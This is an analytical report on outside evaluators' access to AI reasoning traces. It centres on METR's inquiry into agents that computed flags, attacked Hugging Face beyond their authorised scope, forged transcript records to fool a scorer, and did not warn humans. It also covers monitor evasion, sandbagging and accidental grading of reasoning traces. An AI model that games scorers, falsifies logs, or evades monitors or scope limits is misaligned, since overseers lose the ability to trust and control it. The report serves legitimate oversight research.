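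Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to retrieve a "flag" by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, making those tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper and believed that a scorer would review their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

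METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' recorded runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
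| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled about 60% of agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or recorded runs. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want a recorded run to see how the scorer had treated it. METR didn't check the classifications in detail. The evidence supports the claim that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, but not that they had no interest in answers.

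A reader with only a log of the agents' commands could not tell whether they downloaded the private dataset to find solutions or to find clues about the scorer. The reader would also see agents calculate a correct flag and then keep working for days, which makes little sense unless the reader knows what they believed about the scorer.

The agents' messages to each other would have supplied some of that explanation. Complete logs of the agents' actions include these messages, so an investigator without the reasoning would still have had all 70,000 messages and files. In one of them, an agent told its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it checked how an agent had acquired the flag. METR could probably have reached a weaker version of its conclusion from the messages alone. An agent working alone sends no such messages, so its log would contain nothing comparable.

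### What the logs would have left open

The reasoning gave more distinctive evidence of what the agents knew. In the traces, agents told to attack software often recognised that Hugging Face was not a permitted target. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In the sample it checked for this, METR saw no agent decide that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

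The traces also helped show whom the agents wanted to deceive. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified records that showed a false command or output. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer, although someone who found the falsified records in a log could reasonably suspect that the agents were hiding from human investigators. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. METR cautions that its searches could have missed a few much worse cases.

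These falsified records are a problem for anyone who trusts a transcript's action log but doubts its reasoning. In one test, the log showed an output that the recorded command couldn't have produced, and the agent confirmed in its reasoning that the falsification had worked. The forgeries METR found were small and easy to spot, so a careful reader could have caught that one without the reasoning. With a more skilful forgery, the log might look consistent and the reasoning might be the best evidence that something was wrong.

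METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. It suggests one possible explanation, which is that OpenAI tries not to train on these traces, so the agents may have been unconcerned about what a scorer would find in them. If so, a developer that started training on the reasoning could lose the traces as evidence as agents were getting better at falsifying logs.

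METR also looked for agents that considered warning a human. It found between three and six, and none of them gave a warning. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A developer could help the second group by giving agents a reporting channel. In an action log, both groups would look the same as the many agents that never considered warning anyone.

The investigators could read these reasons but couldn't test them. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident, so METR couldn't query it, or edit the history of a run and let the model continue, as AISI did with Mythos 5. In such an experiment, METR might have told the agents that nobody would check their transcripts, to see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

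### What METR could publish about the attack

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others, labelled them as paraphrases, and marked where it was unsure what an agent had meant. Readers of the public report therefore depend partly on summaries by people who had seen the originals.

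OpenAI also set the dates and limits of the inquiry. The investigators didn't examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted no information that was important to the conclusions.

METR acknowledges its own conflict of interest, since it needs good relations with developers. It worried that a serious investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says these concerns affected some judgments during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions openly.

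An anonymous commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, was less impressed and criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter called for editorial independence and for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. This is only one comment, but the comparison highlights a real weakness in the arrangement. METR got most of the records it needed, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, could still decide which of them the public saw.

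METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations.

### Access levels and the EU Code

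In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for agreements between developers and evaluators. They describe access in terms of the model, the information about it and the time allowed, and combine these into three levels:

- Access Level 1 allows an evaluator to query the model and read its outputs and chain of thought, and provides basic information about it.
- Access Level 2 adds, among other things, training the model on the evaluator's own data and seeing the probabilities of its output tokens.
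- Access Level 3 adds full access to the model's internal activations and detailed internal records.

Raw traces thus belong to the lowest level of access, which Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for frontier models. This is reasonable as a ranking by technical depth, since a trace reveals less about a model's construction than its activations do. It implies that AISI had less than the minimum for GPT-5. But their term for this kind of model access, "black-box access", is ambiguous, because they define it as querying a model and seeing its outputs, "sometimes alongside chains-of-thought". An evaluator who signs an agreement for black-box access should check that it explicitly includes the raw trace.

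The levels are also poorly suited to investigating an incident. An evaluator who runs a test and reads the resulting trace has Level 1 access, but evaluators get full transcripts of a developer's internal evaluations only at Level 3. METR received more than a thousand such transcripts from OpenAI but couldn't send the internal model a single prompt, so its access was above the highest level in one respect and below the lowest in another. An agreement meant to prepare for the next incident would have to cover stored transcripts as well as new runs.

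Charnock and colleagues based the levels partly on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as allowing three standards of appropriateness: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They believe these correspond to their three levels, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

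The Code mentions reasoning traces in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, together with their chains of thought. They infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are probably similar. A developer could accept the measure and still reject that inference. A rule about released models also might not have helped METR with the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

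The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. Another standard, AEF-1, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The program itself may be sufficient for testing whether a model can write a working program, but an evaluator could argue that raw traces are necessary for testing whether the model meant to deceive its user. US state laws that require audits will leave room for the same argument if they demand sufficient access without saying whether it includes reasoning.

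### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies had already tried something similar. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic for METR's Frontier Risk Report. He was assigned to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without being caught. The Hugging Face inquiry involved a six-day stay at OpenAI.

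The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that embedded evaluators would need permission to search stored transcripts directly. METR's investigators couldn't search OpenAI's records themselves, so they had to request each dataset and then work out what was missing. It took them three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. With direct access, they could have started with the right ones. Working inside the company would not settle what an evaluator may publish. The investigators read the raw traces on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI still decided how many passages they could quote.

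## Reasons for withholding raw traces, and arrangements that might answer them

Developers have real reasons for withholding raw traces, but most concern customers and competitors and apply less to a vetted evaluator.

### Copying by competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude to improve their own models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, but some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic made these attributions itself, from IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases,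 observations by other companies. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

Full traces are worth this trouble because a student model learns much more from them than from short answers. Zhang and colleagues found that training Qwen on R1's answers and summaries lowered its JEEBench score by about four points, while training it on R1's real traces raised the score by more than 15. Anthropic also says that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. Withholding traces also makes copying easier to spot, because a competitor has to ask for written reasoning thousands of times, and Anthropic has built classifiers to detect that pattern.

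An evaluator under contract is a named organisation, usually with no rival model to train, and it can often work with few traces. METR read 81 from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whereas Zhang's student model was still improving when the number of GPT-5.4 mini answers used to produce its training data rose from 10,000 to 15,000. But an investigation can need far more material. The roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack probably held well over a billion tokens, while 10,000 traces of R1's average length come to about 61 million. A developer has good reason to keep a collection that large on its own premises.

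Vetting also has to be strict. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, so a researcher programme that anyone could join with a plausible application would be a poor way to distribute traces. None of the three campaigns it describes went through a safety evaluator, though, so refusing evaluators access would not have stopped them.

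Withholding traces also hurts auditors more than copiers. On JEEBench, inverted traces gave one small student about half the improvement that real ones did, so hiding the real traces would have deprived a copier of about half the benefit in that test. An auditor loses everything that only the trace could show about a particular run, such as whether the agent in the date run chose to dodge the job, and a reconstruction recovers none of it.

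### Private content and leaks

A model's reasoning can repeat anything the model has read, including a patient's medical record or a company's unreleased accounts. Zhang and colleagues note that traces may also reveal system prompts and safety policies. Traces left unmoderated so that they stay useful to monitors can also contain material too hazardous to publish. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that OpenAI avoided moderating its models' reasoning to keep it informative, which meant that it could contain unsafe material.

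This objection hardly applies to most safety tests, because the evaluator or the developer invented the task and it involves no real person's medical records. Hazardous detail is also a weaker reason to exclude bodies such as AISI, which test dangerous capabilities as part of their work. The objection is much stronger for traces from real use. A developer could remove names and account details before an evaluator reads them, but the evaluator would need to know what the developer had removed. Access could start with traces from the developer's own internal use, where the private information belongs mostly to the company and its staff.

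Each additional reader of the raw traces also adds a risk of leaks. A laptop can go missing, and an evaluator's employee may later take a job with a competitor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI fear losing secrets in these ways. Precautions under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

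OpenAI had already tried strict precautions in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and had them use OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The same precautions would suit raw traces and would address most of the worry about bulk copying.

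A ban on working at two companies could do more harm. METR could still send different people to each company if the ban applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that outsiders could recover hidden traces, including private data and hidden prompts, from some providers' interfaces, so denying evaluators access does not make traces secure.

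### Whether outside readers would change the traces

Developers also fear that showing people the traces would make them less useful for monitoring. Readers would complain about ugly or embarrassing passages, the developer would train the model to stop writing them, and the developer's own monitors would lose the evidence. This pressure to "sanitize" reasoning is why the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend public disclosure. The loss would be hard to notice, because a trace that leaves out a harmful plan looks better than one that states it.

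But reading a trace does not change the model. Training puts direct pressure on the trace when the reward depends on what the trace contains, and in the best-documented cases this happened through mistakes inside the companies. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders, the models that score attempts during reinforcement learning, had been able to see the traces. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of the problem in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

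OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Graders' seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

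Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining doubt is about small effects. Two graders that can't see the trace might disagree in 3% of cases because their instructions differ slightly, so a 1% effect from seeing the trace could go undetected.

In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader lowers its reward only in those, so the penalty falls on 15 attempts in every million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Over a very long training run, the model might still learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning without any change in its monitorability score. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed such concerning thoughts. It expects that the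 traces would still reveal most harmful actions, so the main loss would be evidence about the model's goals.

Outsiders can't settle this, partly because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning as a commercial secret. Redwood suggested that OpenAI could instead publish the average difference in reward between graders that see the trace and graders that don't, divided by the normal variation in reward.

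Redwood Research had itself misjudged OpenAI before the disclosure. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its traces free of such pressure, partly because OpenAI's models openly described misbehaviour in their reasoning. Candid traces from some runs evidently do not show that every grader lacked access to the traces.

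Confidential reading can still put some pressure on the traces. If METR reports that a model openly plans its cheats, the developer could train the model not to cheat, or it could penalise traces that mention cheating and get a better report next time. Penalising the traces is more tempting if the finding is published. But the developer's own monitors create the same temptation every day, with no outsider to object. Even training the model not to cheat may have side effects, since training a model to produce better outputs can also change how it reasons.

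An agreement could forbid the developer from using outside evaluators' judgments of traces as a training signal, and let the evaluators check what the graders can see. They might then protect the traces from training pressure more than they add to it.

### Less evidence in newer traces

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. The Stack quotes the system card as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline is not limited to very short answers. If the decline continues, developers will take on the burdens and risks of providing access to raw traces for weaker and weaker evidence, and traces that contain very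 little may falsely reassure evaluators.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times. It also reports that several safety experts fear other companies will extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

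The decline is real, but OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It sensibly concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the trace.

Outsiders also have more reason to check a developer's conclusions when its model is harder to monitor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment. If the flags depended partly on reasoning, some of the drop could have come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. An evaluator with the raw traces and actions could look for misbehaviour the monitor missed.

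Developers may also be able to slow the decline. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

Another approach is to train the model to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, has a model attempt each prompt several times and gives each trace this reward:

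r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

Here x is the prompt, z the trace, o the output and |o| the output's length in tokens. p(o | x, z) is the probability of the output after its own trace, and p̄(o | x) is its average probability over all the traces sampled for the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent in the date run makes four attempts, and the hard-coded file has a probability of 0.8 after the trace that announces the hard-coding and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the trace had contained only general remarks about leap years, and the file had been equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

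No monitor takes part in the scoring, so training doesn't directly reward the model for fooling one. A second term in the training objective limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given trace, which makes it harder to turn the trace into a private code.

The researchers tried this on a small Qwen model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with a false positive rate of 3.9%, and the share of solutions that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. They also trained a DeepSeek model whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether that model would give an unsafe response.

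This is promising but not yet an answer to Astra. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats, and the experiments used much weaker models in controlled settings. The reward also covers only reasoning that helps predict the output. A thought such as "this looks like a test" gets no reward if the model would have given the same answer without it, so the method may not help much with evaluation awareness.

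### Arrangements short of unrestricted access

Developers can choose arrangements between handing over every trace and handing over none. These differ mainly in what an evaluator can check independently.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can verify | What it has to take on trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs monitors and reports the results | Whether the figures are consistent with each other and with tests of the public model | The traces, the monitor's accuracy and the choice of runs | Existing practice |
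| The evaluator writes queries and the developer runs them | How often a behaviour of the evaluator's choosing turns up | That the developer searched every trace, and that the hits are genuine | Mostly a proposal |
| The evaluator reads a random sample of raw traces | A limit on how common a written behaviour is | That the list of traces was complete | A proposal, though METR has read small sets |
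| The evaluator reads traces on site | What the model wrote in particular runs, and the surrounding context | That the developer supplied all the relevant runs | Existing practice, on short visits |
| The evaluator compares summaries with raw traces | How often the summariser drops or adds something | That the vendor keeps using the same summariser | A proposal |

OpenAI already monitors the full traces of its internal models and monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. It has also added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models, including GPT-5 and o3, and released much of the test suite, which lets other developers run the same tests on their own models.

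Evaluator-written queries would let outsiders help decide what the developer looks for, without any traces leaving the company. Redwood's request for a measurement of the graders is close to such a query. The evaluator could test the search by having the developer mix in 50 traces known to contain the behaviour. If the query finds 40 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of real cases that resemble them. The evaluator can't identify false alarms from counts alone, and in AISI's case study every flagged run that people read was a false positive. The evaluator should also be able to read a random sample of the hits.

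Random sampling can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to search for. If a share q of all traces contains the behaviour, the probability that n random traces include at least one case is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1% and n at 300, the probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Rarer behaviour requires much larger samples.

| Share of traces with the behaviour | Chance that 300 traces include at least one | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
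|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.25%, or one in 400 | 53% | About 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

OpenAI found serious overreach by GPT-5.6 Sol in about one in 400 coding tasks, so a sample of 300 would have had only a slightly better than even chance of including a case. The calculation also depends on the trace showing the behaviour and the reader noticing it. If 1% of runs involve cheating but only 60% of those traces show it, the chance of finding a case in 300 runs falls to 84%.

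An evaluator who doesn't find the behaviour in 300 traces can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of traces overall. If the evaluator finds three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. At R1's average length, 300 traces come to about 1.8 million tokens, so a model would probably have to do much of the reading.

The evaluator has to choose the sample of traces. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the transcripts OpenAI first selected covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A developer could create a cryptographic fingerprint of each trace as the model writes it, and give the evaluator the full list of fingerprints. The evaluator would pick 300 at random and ask for the corresponding traces. If the developer had altered a trace, its fingerprint would no longer match. The list might still omit some runs, so the evaluator would also have to compare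 it with usage records.

Summariser audits need a different sample. To estimate how often summaries keep a remark about testing, to within about 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 100 traces that contain such a remark. If only 1% of traces do, the evaluator would have to read about 10,000 random traces to find that many, so it would be better to find them with a query first. The results would help every customer who reads summaries, but only until the vendor changed the summariser.

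On-site reading provides the most context, and current proposals would extend it considerably. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) asks that evaluators get the same access as employees, because testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers and that subversive reasoning would not go unnoticed. An evaluator could hardly test the claim about reasoning without raw traces.

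Existing agreements are more modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November, but says they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

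None of these arrangements guarantees that the public learns the result. According to The Indian Express, as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators publish. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, however, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.
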